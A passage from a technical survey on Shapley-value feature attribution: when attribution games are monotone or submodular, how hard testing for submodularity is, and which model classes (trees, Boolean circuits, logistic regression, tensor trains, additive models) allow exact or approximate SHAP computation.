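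Without such corrections, the ranking may not distinguish between nodes at all. *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) describes a network with two separate groups, of 10 and 3 nodes, in which any node activates its whole group. A node in the large group reaches 10 nodes and one in the small group reaches 3, but all 13 have a Shapley value of 1, because the members of each group share its total equally. Choosing two nodes by Shapley value could therefore take both from the large group and activate only 10 nodes, while the greedy algorithm takes one from each group and activates all 13. More generally, every node has a Shapley value of 1 in any network where influence is equally strong in both directions along every link.

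One can also assign a Shapley value to a whole group of starting nodes, which avoids adding up individual values. *Maximizing Influence-Based Group Shapley Centrality* (Becker, D'Angelo and Gilbert, 2021) shows that finding the best group of k nodes by this measure is hard even to approximate. The paper's greedy algorithm guarantees slightly less than (1 − 1/e)/k of the optimum, or about 6% for ten nodes.

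For estimating the individual values, Chen and Teng adapt a sampling technique from influence maximization. It picks a random node and traces the links backwards, keeping each with the probability that influence would pass along it, to find the set R of all nodes that would have activated the chosen one. To select k starting nodes, one looks for k nodes that together belong to as many of these sets as possible, which is a task for the greedy algorithm. To estimate Shapley values, one divides one unit of credit equally among the members of each set, since each is equally likely to come first in a random order. With n nodes in the network, the Shapley value of node u is

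$$\phi_u = n\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{u\in R\}}{|R|}\right],$$

where the numerator is 1 if u belongs to R and 0 otherwise. If the k-th largest Shapley value is at least 1, their algorithm guarantees, with high probability, a relative error of at most ε for every node above it. For the remaining nodes, the error is at most ε times the k-th largest value. They ran the algorithm on networks of up to 4.8 million nodes.

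## Which feature-attribution games are monotone and submodular

Games that explain a single prediction are usually not monotone, because learning a feature's value can raise or lower the expected output. Games that measure how well a set of features predicts a target over a whole dataset are monotone. However, the standard proofs that these games are submodular or supermodular require assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Real datasets rarely satisfy these assumptions exactly, and a small number of queries cannot confirm that a game is submodular.

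### Small models on binary inputs

Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, the input to explain is all ones, and absent features take a baseline value of 0. A linear model gives an additive game, in which each feature adds its weight to any coalition it joins. An OR of the features gives a submodular game, because the first feature to join changes the output from 0 to 1 and the others add nothing. An AND gives a supermodular game, because only the last feature to join changes the output.

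The model (x₁ OR x₂) + (x₂ AND x₃) gives a game that is neither submodular nor supermodular. Once feature 2 is present, feature 1's contribution falls from 1 to 0 and feature 3's rises from 0 to 1. The sampling guarantee for monotone submodular and supermodular games still holds, because the game is the sum of a monotone submodular game and a monotone supermodular one. In each part, a feature's largest contribution is at most n times its Shapley value, and by additivity the same is true of the sum. Permutation sampling does not require knowing the two parts.

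Whether a game is submodular also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a logistic regression starts from log-odds of −4 and each of four features adds 2. On the log-odds scale, the game is additive. On the probability scale, the output goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 as features are added, so the contributions are 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.10, which rise and then fall as in a majority vote.

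If absent features are random instead of fixed at 0, the structure can also change from one input to the next. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output of x₁ OR x₂ is then 0.75, and the contributions under the conditional rule are:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Feature 1 joins first, last | Feature 2 joins first, last | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | Monotone, submodular |
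| (1, 0) | 0.25, 0.5 | −0.25, 0 | Not monotone, supermodular |
| (0, 0) | −0.25, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.5 | Not monotone, submodular |

A linear model with independent features avoids this. Feature i contributes its weight times the difference between x_i and its average, regardless of which other features are known, so n queries give all the Shapley values exactly. Dependence between features removes this advantage. The game of A, B and C came from the linear model 6a + 4c, with b a copy of a, at the input where all three features are +1. At the input where all three are −1, every worth changes sign. A then contributes −6 if it joins first and 0 if it joins after B, so the game is supermodular and no longer monotone.

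### Why single predictions rarely give monotone games

Under the conditional rule, the game can be monotone for every input only if the model's output never varies. Suppose we know the features in S and then learn feature i. The new expected prediction, averaged over the possible values of feature i, equals the expectation we started with. So if some values raise the expected prediction, others must lower it, and the game is not monotone for inputs with those values.

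With a baseline rule, every game is monotone if the model's output never decreases when a feature increases and the baseline sets every feature to its lowest value. The logistic regression above is an example, and it also shows that these conditions do not guarantee submodularity.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a closely related game for classifiers. The value of a set of features is the probability that the classifier's decision stays the same when those features are fixed and the rest are random. When a binary classifier labels the input 1, this is SHAP's conditional game, apart from the constant that sets the empty coalition's value to 0. The paper shows that the game for a single input need not be monotone, submodular or supermodular, even if all inputs are equally likely.

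Bassan and colleagues prove that averaging the same probability over all inputs always makes the game monotone, and makes it supermodular if the features are independent. They also study a contrastive game, in which a set's value is the average probability that the decision changes when the features in the set are random and the rest stay fixed. This game is submodular if the features are independent. It is the dual of the first game, so the two have the same Shapley values.

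The supermodularity is easiest to explain for a yes/no classifier, where the averaged worth is a constant plus twice the variance of the expected prediction given S. If the features are independent, the total variance splits into non-negative parts, one for each set of features that interact. A coalition explains a part if it contains all of that part's features, so a feature completes at least as many parts when it joins a larger coalition. For the OR of two random bits, each bit alone explains a variance of 1/16 and the two together explain 3/16, so the averaged game has increasing returns, even though the game for the input (1, 1) has diminishing returns.

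Permutation sampling therefore has a relative-error guarantee for the averaged game if the features are independent and one can evaluate the averages. Those Shapley values describe the model as a whole but do not explain any particular prediction.

### Information about a target

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that a game can also represent a model's loss over a dataset. Suppose a coalition is worth the reduction in expected log loss that the best possible predictor achieves by using its features. This equals the mutual information between the features X_S and the target Y, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y the features remove. The game is monotone, because the best predictor can ignore a useless feature. (A model trained on limited data may not, so measured performance can fall when features are added.)

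*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that this game is submodular if the features are independent of one another once the target is known, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes. For example, suppose three sensors report a random bit, each with an independent 10% chance of error. The first sensor provides 0.53 bits of information, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds 0.12. Each new report adds less because the earlier ones already predict part of it.

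Their counterexample is the exclusive-or of two random bits. Greedy selection also fails on this example. The two bits are independent, but once the result is known, each determines the other.

A formula that Iyer and Bilmes (2014), in *Algorithms for Approximate Minimization of the Difference Between Submodular Functions, with Applications*, use for feature selection explains both cases:

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(X_S) - H(X_S \mid Y).$$

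Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the features in bits, and both terms on the right are monotone and submodular in S. If the features are independent given the target, the second term is additive, and subtracting it leaves a submodular game. If the features are unconditionally independent, the first term is additive, and the game is supermodular. Permutation sampling has a relative guarantee in both cases. In general, neither term is additive, and the game can have increasing returns for some feature sets and diminishing returns for others.

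Authors disagree about how often the first condition holds. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) considers it satisfied in many practical problems, while *Information-theoretic Feature Selection via Tensor Decomposition and Submodularity* (2020) calls it very restrictive and unrealistic. The second view seems more accurate for ordinary tabular data. Height and weight, for instance, remain related among people with the same diagnosis. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, for diminishing returns. An exact copy of a noisy sensor violates it, yet returns still diminish because the copy adds nothing once the original is present.

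*Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) relaxes the condition for choosing among kinds of input, such as images and text. It allows disjoint groups of inputs to share up to ε bits of information once the target is known. A feature's contribution can then rise by at most ε as the coalition grows, so its largest contribution is at most nφ + ε, where φ is its Shapley value. If φ is at least ε/n, this bound is at most 2nφ, and the sampling guarantee needs only twice as many orders as before. Features with much smaller values can lose the guarantee.

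### Explained variance and the submodularity ratio

For linear regression, the usual measure of predictive power is R², the fraction of the target's variance that the best linear combination of the chosen features explains. It is monotone, and additive if the features are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, whether R² is submodular depends on the target. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the target is X₁ + X₂, each feature alone explains 95% of the variance, and the second adds 5%. If the target is X₁ − X₂, each alone explains 5%, but together they explain 100%.

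Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio γ to measure how far a game is from submodular:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S}\; \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\bigl(v(L\cup\{i\})-v(L)\bigr)}{v(L\cup S)-v(L)}.$$

The numerator adds up what each player in S contributes to L separately, and the denominator is what they contribute together. The minimum is over disjoint coalitions L and S, usually with limits on the choice of L and the size of S. The game is submodular if the ratio is at least 1 for every L and S. For the target X₁ − X₂, γ is (0.05 + 0.05)/1 = 0.1. Das and Kempe prove that for R², γ is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix, which is also 0.1 here. Strong correlation lowers this bound, so γ can be low, but it isn't always.

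They measured the ratio while selecting two to eight features from real datasets. In one task they predicted house prices in Boston from 15 features, and in another they predicted life expectancy in 65 countries from 29 World Bank indicators. The ratio was above 0.2 but mostly below 0.4. A ratio of 0.4 guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 33% of the best possible R², but in these tests greedy selection was optimal or nearly optimal. When they ignored sets of features that would improve the fit by at most 20%, the ratio rose to 0.8 or more.

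A good submodularity ratio helps greedy selection, but it does not make Shapley values easy to approximate. Consider a game with 20 players in which 19 add 1 each, and player i adds 0.5 to one hidden coalition of ten others and nothing to any other coalition. The submodularity ratio is 0.53, which guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 41% of the optimum. Player i's Shapley value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and without the hidden coalition it would be 0. An algorithm with a relative guarantee must distinguish these two values, so it would have to find the hidden coalition among 92,378 candidates.

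The ratio does not detect this because, as *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) points out, it measures each separate gain from the same starting set. A guarantee for Shapley values requires comparing one player's contributions to different coalitions. If no contribution of a player exceeds c times what it adds when it joins first, its largest contribution is at most cn times its Shapley value, and sampling works with c times as many orders. In the example, player i adds nothing when it joins first, so no such c exists.

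### Measurements on current models

Most recent attribution papers that use submodularity study greedy selection rather than Shapley values, and they differ on whether their games are submodular. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) states that its two scores for sets of image regions are monotone and submodular. *Less is More* (2025) assumes neither property for its score, and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions among regions may prevent exact submodularity in practical networks.

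*PhaseWin* (2026) presents a faster version of greedy search for image regions. The method saves fewer evaluations on the vision model Florence-2 than on another, Grounding DINO, which the paper describes as consistent with weaker local submodularity in Florence-2. Some scores can be submodular only if they are additive. One example adds the effect of showing a set of regions alone to the effect of removing it. The second effect is the dual of the first, so the score is its own dual. Because the dual of a submodular game is supermodular, the score would have to be both if it were submodular, and only additive games are both.

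*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured both properties for parts of a prompt, using the language model's benchmark score as the worth. Its selection logs contained no violations of submodularity, but monotonicity failed. Removing a part raised the score for 3% of the parts in a prompt for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and for 4% in a prompt for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. The paper also estimates a submodularity ratio from 400 random pairs of sets. The smallest ratio in a sample cannot be lower than the true minimum, so a high estimate does not prove that the true minimum is high. If the estimate is 0, the method does not provide the guarantee that depends on it.

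In data valuation, Chi and colleagues' bound on selecting data by Shapley value assumes that the game is monotone and submodular. The bound also covers leave-one-out scores, which credit each example with what it adds to all the others, and Banzhaf values. Real training data can violate the assumption, since adding a mislabelled example may lower a model's accuracy.

A game that is only close to submodular may also lack an approximation guarantee. Horel and Singer (2016) show in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* that if every coalition's worth is within a relative error ε of its worth in a monotone submodular game, and ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, no algorithm with polynomially many queries can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best coalition's worth. Similarly, in the hidden-coalition example, every coalition's worth is within 5% of its worth in an additive game, but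 player i's Shapley value still has no relative guarantee. Closeness does limit the additive error, because changing each worth by at most α changes each Shapley value by at most 2α.

### Testing for submodularity

Four coalitions are enough to prove that a game is not submodular: S, S with player i, S with player j, and S with both. These four form a square, which is violated if i adds more value to S with j than to S alone. Confirming that a game is submodular requires checking every square, about 50 million of them with 20 players, because even one unevaluated coalition could be part of a violated square.

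Property testing is an easier problem. A tester must accept every submodular game and reject every game that would need at least some fixed fraction of its worths changed to become submodular. It may give either answer for other games. In *Is submodularity testable?*, Seshadhri and Vondrák (2010) analysed the natural method, which checks random squares and rejects the game if any of them violates submodularity. They proved that, for a fixed fraction, 2^(O(√n log n)) squares are enough, which is far fewer than 2^n but not polynomial.

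They also showed how hard violations can be to find. One of their games has exactly one violated square, but making it submodular requires changing about 2^(n/2) worths, or about 10^15 for 100 players. Repairing that square creates violations elsewhere, which require further changes.

Palit and Yoshida (2026), in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, proved that no method can do much better. If the fraction is below one in 100 million, every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries for a game with n players, even if it chooses its queries adaptively and is allowed to make occasional mistakes. Their proof scatters violated squares at random, so finding one takes a number of queries exponential in √n. The bound describes how the number of queries grows with n, and it is weak for games of ordinary size. It is only 4 queries for 100 players and about a million for 10,000.

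Each violated square in this proof misses submodularity by only 2^(−n). Testing is much easier if the size of the changes matters and not just their number. Blais and Bommireddi (2016) proved in *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* that, for worths between 0 and 1, a constant number of queries can then distinguish submodular games from those that are far from submodular on average. The constant depends on the required accuracy but not on the number of players.

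Neither kind of test can certify the guarantee for Shapley values. The game with the hidden coalition differs from an additive game in a single worth, so a tester may accept it. A random check can find violations but cannot rule them out. After 400 random squares without a violation, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of all squares are violated, which for 100 players could still be 10^31 squares. A guarantee therefore has to be based on how the game arises, for example through a proof that it is a coverage function.

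### Splitting a game into two submodular parts

One way around these difficulties is to write the game as a difference of two monotone submodular games, v = f − g, which is always possible. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value in v is its value in f minus its value in g, and permutation sampling has a relative guarantee for both f and g. Iyer and Bilmes construct f by adding a large enough multiple of the square root of the coalition's size to v, and g is the added term. Finding the smallest multiple that works can take exponential time, but a known bound on the worths is enough to choose a multiple that is large enough.

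The relative guarantee does not carry over to a difference of two estimates, and mutual information is a difference of two entropies. Suppose a feature's Shapley values in the two entropy games are 10 and 9.99 bits, so that its share of the information is 0.01 bits. If both estimates are within 1%, their difference can be anything from −0.19 to 0.21 bits. Guaranteeing the difference to within 10% requires both estimates to be within 0.005%. Because the number of sampled orders grows as the inverse square of the error, this takes 4 million times as many orders as estimating each value to within 10%.

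The square-root construction can turn an easy game into a hard one. Take an AND of 20 features, each with a Shapley value of 0.05. The smallest multiple that makes f submodular is 331, which gives each feature a value of 74.06 in f and 74.01 in g. Symmetry gives the values in g exactly, but a 1% error in f is still about 15 times the 0.05 we want. By the Chernoff formula, estimating all 20 values to within 10% with probability 3/4 requires about 67 billion orders for f, but only 30,000 for the original game, which is supermodular.

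There are infinitely many other splits, as *Discrete and Continuous Difference of Submodular Minimization* (2025) notes, and some are worse. *Monotonic Decompositions of Submodular Set Functions* (2024) proves that both parts can be infinite-alternating, which for finite games means they are coverage functions. For the AND of 20 features, one such split gives each feature a Shapley value of 26,214.40 in one part and 26,214.35 in the other.

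No general method of splitting a game can avoid this cancellation. If a method could always find parts that were easy to evaluate, with Shapley values larger than their difference by at most a polynomial factor, sampling the parts would give a relative guarantee for every game. No such guarantee is possible for the tie-breaking game with one hidden coalition.

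## Model classes with exact algorithms, and classes where approximation is also hard

An algorithm that can read the model's structure, instead of only querying the model, can sometimes compute exact Shapley values without enumerating every coalition. Whether this takes polynomial time depends on the type of model, the distribution of the features, and the rule for absent features. For some types of model, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a loose bound on the relative error.

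### From expected outputs to Shapley values

If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal rules are the same. A coalition's worth is then the model's expected output with the coalition's features fixed and the others random, minus a constant. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing exact Shapley values in this case is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor.

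One direction follows from efficiency, since subtracting all the attributions from the prediction leaves the expected output.

For the other direction, recall Owen's formula, in which every other feature is known with probability q. If g(q) is feature i's expected contribution in that case, its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g(q)\,dq.$$

A feature that takes its actual value with probability q, and a random value otherwise, is still an independent random feature with a different distribution. So g(q) is the difference between two expected outputs, one with feature i fixed and one with it random. With n features, g is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it, which is enough to integrate it exactly. Van den Broeck and colleagues do the equivalent by solving a system of linear equations. With 20 features, this takes 40 expected outputs per feature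 instead of one for each of about a million coalitions.

For the OR of two random bits at the input (1, 1), g(q) is (1 − q)/4. Its integral is 1/8, the average of the contributions of 0.25 and 0 found earlier.

The theorem makes Shapley values easy to compute for several types of model. The expected output of a linear regression is its output at the average feature values. In a decision tree, every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. The expected output of a sum of trees is the sum of their expected outputs, so Shapley values are also easy to compute for boosted trees and for random forests that average their trees' predictions.

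### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the expected output is #P-hard to compute even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute too.

Their proof counts the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9, take a logistic regression with log-odds of

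$$12\,(3x_1+5x_2+7x_3+9x_4-12.5).$$

The output is close to 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than 12, and close to 0 otherwise. Each of the 16 inputs can be paired with its opposite, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and vice versa. Exactly one of the two sums in a pair exceeds 12, unless both equal 12. The average output would therefore be about 8/16 if there were no equal splits, but it is about 7/16 because 3 + 9 = 5 + 7. With 100 numbers, one equal split would change the average by only about 10^−30, which is too little to detect from an approximate average.

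The expected output is thus easy to approximate here, but an attribution may not be. We can add a fifth feature with a weight of 12, the weight the number 1 would get, and explain the input in which every feature is 1. The new feature has a noticeable effect only when the other numbers included add up to exactly 12. If no subset had this sum, the new feature's attribution would be almost 0, and steeper weights would bring it as close to 0 as we like. With n other features and at least one such subset, the attribution is at least about 1/((n + 1)2^(n+1)). An approximation with any relative guarantee would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve the subset-sum problem, as in weighted majority games.

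The difficulty disappears if we explain the log-odds instead of the probability. This changes the game, but the new game is additive when the features are independent, so its exact Shapley values take almost no time to compute.

### When features depend on one another

Without independence, the conditional game can be hard even for a model that returns one of its features. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which features X₁ to Xₙ are independent once X₀ is known, and a model that returns X₀. If X₀ is absent, a coalition's worth depends on the probability that X₀ is 1 given the known features. By Bayes' rule, this probability is a logistic function of a sum with one term per known feature, so the hardness again comes from the equal-split problem. Deciding whether the attribution to X₀ exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. But in their hard cases the attribution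 is never much below 1/2, so sampling can easily estimate it to within a few percent.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values is also #P-hard under the empirical distribution, which gives every record in a dataset the same probability. This is again true even for models that return a single feature. The problem is hard even though one can find the expected output by averaging the model's output over all records, and the worth of a coalition by averaging over the records that match the input on the known features.

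Exact computation is hard here because each coalition can have a different set of matching records. It is #P-hard to count the pairs of a coalition and a set of records in which every record agrees with the input on the whole coalition, and a version of this counting problem reduces to computing Shapley values. Sampling still has an additive guarantee if the outputs are bounded, because computing a coalition's worth takes only one pass through the data.

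### The games that TreeSHAP solves

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, which computes attributions for tree models in polynomial time. They presented it as an exact algorithm for the conditional game, but Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that it does not compute the conditional expectation. Their hardness result implies that no polynomial-time correction exists under the usual assumptions. The name TreeSHAP now refers to algorithms for two other games.

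The original version goes down the tree from the root, following the input's branch at each node that tests a known feature. At other nodes, it averages the results from the two branches, weighted by how many training records went each way. These weights do not account for known features that the tree tests further down.

Suppose a dataset has six records with two binary features: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The model is the OR of the features, and the input is (0, 0). Two different trees compute the same OR, one testing feature 1 first and the other testing feature 2 first. The expected outputs are:

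| Known features | Conditional | Marginal | Tree testing 1 first | Tree testing 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Feature 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Feature 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3, −1/3 | −5/12, −1/4 | −1/4, −5/12 |

The two trees give the same output for every input, but their attributions rank the features in opposite orders. The attributions therefore depend on the tree's structure as well as the function it computes.

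The other version of TreeSHAP uses the marginal rule, also called the interventional rule. Each background record defines a baseline game, and by additivity, the Shapley values under the marginal rule are the averages of the Shapley values of these games.

Within a baseline game, each leaf can be treated separately. Some features on the path to the leaf may satisfy its conditions only with the input's value, and others only with the record's value. Call these sets A and B, with a and b members. The model reaches the leaf exactly when the coalition contains all of A and none of B. (If some feature satisfies the conditions with neither value, the leaf is out of reach.) For a leaf of value 1, the Shapley values are

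$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for members of } A, \qquad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for members of } B.$$

A thousand trees with 64 leaves each and 100 background records require 6.4 million such calculations, however many features there are.

This speed does not contradict the #P-hardness result, because the marginal rule uses the same records for every coalition. An algorithm can therefore solve the game for each record separately and average the results. Under the conditional rule, the set of records depends on the coalition, so the calculation does not split by record.

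### Circuits with easy counting

Arenas and colleagues study models that are Boolean circuits, which combine true/false features through AND, OR and NOT gates. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes Shapley values exactly for deterministic and decomposable circuits, if the features are independent. A circuit is deterministic if no assignment makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. It is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate have no features in common.

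"x or y" is not deterministic, since both can be true, but the equivalent "x, or else not-x and y" is. With both properties, the probability that an OR gate is true is the sum of its inputs' probabilities, because the alternatives exclude one another. For an AND gate it is the product, because the inputs are independent.

For Shapley values, the algorithm stores a list of numbers at each gate. Entry k is the sum of the gate's expected output over all coalitions of k features drawn from those the gate depends on. At an AND gate with two inputs, a coalition of k features splits into k₁ from one input and k₂ from the other, so the algorithm multiplies entry k₁ of the first input by entry k₂ of the second and sums these products over all k₁ + k₂ = k. At an OR gate, it adds the inputs' entries after correcting for features that only one input depends on. Arenas and colleagues run this calculation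 twice, with the feature of interest set to 1 and then to 0, and combine the differences using the Shapley weights. For a circuit with |C| connections and n features, this takes on the order of |C|n² arithmetic operations.

In one example, a conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or, failing that, both a new framework and nice applications. Suppose each feature is true with probability 1/2. A paper that has everything except the deep result is accepted, and its attributions are 23/64 for following the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing deep result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications.

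Decision trees can be converted into such circuits, and some circuits are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. The result extends to features with any finite number of values.

If a circuit need have only one of the two properties, the problem becomes #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. By efficiency, the number of inputs that a model M accepts is

$$2^n\Bigl(M(x)-\sum_i \phi_i\Bigr).$$

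For the conference, this is 16 × (1 − 44/64) = 5. Exact Shapley values therefore solve the counting problem for any circuit. Rewriting a circuit with only OR and NOT gates makes it decomposable, because decomposability only restricts AND gates. Similarly, rewriting it with only AND and NOT gates makes it deterministic, because determinism only restricts OR gates. Counting is therefore as hard for circuits with just one of these properties as it is for circuits in general.

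### A count with an FPRAS and a score without one

Formulas in disjunctive normal form are decomposable but not necessarily deterministic. Counting their solutions has an FPRAS, but Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any relative error below 100% for the formulas' SHAP values unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms.

The simplest proof takes a formula F and forms "F or x", where x is a new variable. All variables are independent and equally likely to be true or false, and x is true in the input. Let p_S be the probability that F is true when the variables in coalition S have their input values. With x known, "F or x" is certainly true. With x unknown, it is true with probability (1 + p_S)/2. The contribution of x is therefore

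$$1-\frac{1+p_S}{2}=\frac{1-p_S}{2}.$$

The positive term is the worth with x, and the negative term is the worth without it. An FPRAS can estimate both to within 1%, but if F is almost always true, both are close to 1 and nearly cancel, leaving only the probability that F is false. That probability can be far smaller than the error in either estimate. If a formula with 50 variables is false for only one assignment, adding x to the empty coalition raises its worth by 4 × 10^−16.

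The SHAP value of x measures how often F is false, while the FPRAS estimates how often it is true. The value is 0 exactly when F is true for every assignment. An algorithm with a relative guarantee would have to detect this case, which is as hard as solving any NP-complete problem.

It is easy to check whether a monotone formula, which has no negations, can be false, because it suffices to set every variable to false. Arenas and colleagues nevertheless extend the result to monotone formulas with at most two variables in each alternative. From a network of n nodes, they build a formula with the alternative "a and b" for every pair of nodes without a link. If the variables for a set of nodes are true and the rest are false, the formula is false exactly when the set is a clique, meaning that all its nodes are linked to one another. The SHAP value of x is then a weighted count of cliques.

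It is NP-hard to distinguish networks that have a clique of m nodes from those whose largest clique has at most m/3 nodes. The proof replaces each of the n nodes with n² linked copies so that this difference shows up in the SHAP value. For 20 nodes and m = 9, the proof's bounds imply that the SHAP values in the two cases differ by a factor of more than 2^1167, so even a very poor relative approximation would tell the cases apart.

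This does not conflict with the sampling guarantee for diminishing returns. If F is monotone and every variable is true in the input, p_S can only rise as S grows, so the contribution of x never rises. Permutation sampling with exact worths would then have a relative guarantee for x. But computing even one worth exactly is #P-hard, and the error in an approximate worth can be much larger than x's contribution.

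Ranking features can be hard too. Under the same assumption, Arenas and colleagues prove that no fast randomized algorithm can always decide which of two features has the higher SHAP value, even for monotone formulas with at most three variables in each alternative. Their proof constructs a series of reference networks with known values that fall by roughly half at each step. A fast ranking algorithm could compare an unknown value with these references and so give a relative approximation, which they have already ruled out.

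An additive guarantee is still easy to obtain. One draws a random feature order and a random input, copies the values of the features before i from the input being explained into the random input, and runs the model with and without copying feature i as well. The difference between the two outputs lies between −1 and 1 and is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value of i. By Hoeffding's inequality, 73,778 repetitions are enough to estimate one Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

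### Sums of trees and votes of trees

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that marginal and baseline Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees when a hidden Markov model generates the features. Computing conditional Shapley values remains #P-hard for the same models and feature distributions. A hidden Markov model generates features one after another, each depending on a hidden state that can change at every step. It can represent independent features, and also empirical data if the hidden state is the record's number.

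The algorithm represents both the model and the distribution as weighted automata, which read the features in sequence and multiply by a matrix at each step. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so another automaton can track it by counting the coalition's members. Combining the automata sums over all coalitions without listing them.

Shapley values are much harder to compute for a random forest that outputs the majority vote of its trees than for one that outputs their average. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing them for the majority vote is NP-hard even with a single fixed baseline, which involves no distribution. Their proof uses a logical formula with m conditions that must all hold. Each condition gets a tree that votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature is 1, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so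 the forest outputs yes only if all m condition trees vote yes.

If the input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, each coalition corresponds to one assignment. The extra feature's Shapley value is positive if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Under the usual assumption, this also rules out any relative guarantee.

Even baseline Shapley values are also intractable to compute exactly for neural networks with sigmoid activations, because these networks can represent weighted majority games. The choice of which output to explain can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. For example, the raw score of a boosted ensemble is a sum of trees, so its attributions can be computed exactly in polynomial time, but those for its probability or final label generally cannot.

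### Tensor trains and narrow networks

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the exact results to a broader class of models, using the marginal rule. One can write the outputs of a model with n binary features as an array with 2^n entries. A tensor network stores such an array as a combination of smaller ones. In a tensor train, the smaller arrays form a chain with one link per feature, and each output is a product of matrices, one for each feature value. The sum of the features, for instance, needs only 2 × 2 matrices:

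$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&x_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x_1+x_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Computing SHAP values is #P-hard for general tensor networks. It takes polynomial time if both the model and the distribution are tensor trains, because the Shapley weights also form a tensor train and the three chains combine into one. This result applies to trees, sums of trees and linear models, and the permitted distributions include hidden Markov models.

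The calculation also suits parallel computers. Multiplying a chain of 1,024 matrices in sequence takes 1,023 multiplications, but enough processors can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously and finish in ten rounds. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the total time then grows only as a power of log n.

In a binarized neural network, all weights and activations are +1 or −1, so a neuron's output depends only on whether enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights. Computing exact SHAP values for these networks is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not make the problem tractable. If the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time at any depth. These results hold for independent features, empirical distributions and tensor-train distributions.

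Width matters because an algorithm that reads the features one at a time must keep a separate count for each neuron in the first layer. With W neurons and thresholds of at most R, there are about R^W combinations of counts. With thresholds of 100, three neurons give about a million combinations, but 100 neurons give about 10^200. The result therefore covers deep, very narrow networks but not networks of ordinary width. For those, the alternatives include certified bounds on the Shapley values.

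### Additive models

A generalized additive model applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results. Analysts consider these models easy to interpret because they can plot each function on its own. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that exact SHAP values may still be hard to compute, even with independent features.

If the output is the sum itself, as in regression, feature i has a Shapley value of

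$$\phi_i=\beta_i\bigl(f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]\bigr),$$

where f_i is its function and β_i its coefficient. The only difficulty is the average. It is easy to compute if the feature has a short list of possible values, or if f_i is a spline, which consists of polynomial pieces. But if f_i is a neural network or a boosted ensemble and the feature is a 32-bit number, there are over four billion values to average. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete for such components in general. Rounding the feature to 256 values before training removes the difficulty, since one can then evaluate f_i at all of them.

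If the model instead outputs a yes/no label, depending on whether the sum reaches a threshold, computing exact SHAP values is #P-complete even for features with only two values. Approximating them with a relative error guarantee is also hard, for the same reason as in weighted majority games. For features with few possible values, Bassan and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, which makes exact computation feasible if the coefficients are small whole numbers.

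### Exact cost and approximability

In the table, "additive only" means that sampling guarantees a bound on the additive error, but a guarantee on the relative error would imply fast randomized algorithms for NP-complete problems. "Additive" means that sampling has the additive guarantee and the hardness results above do not settle whether a relative one exists. Both labels apply only when the outputs have known bounds.

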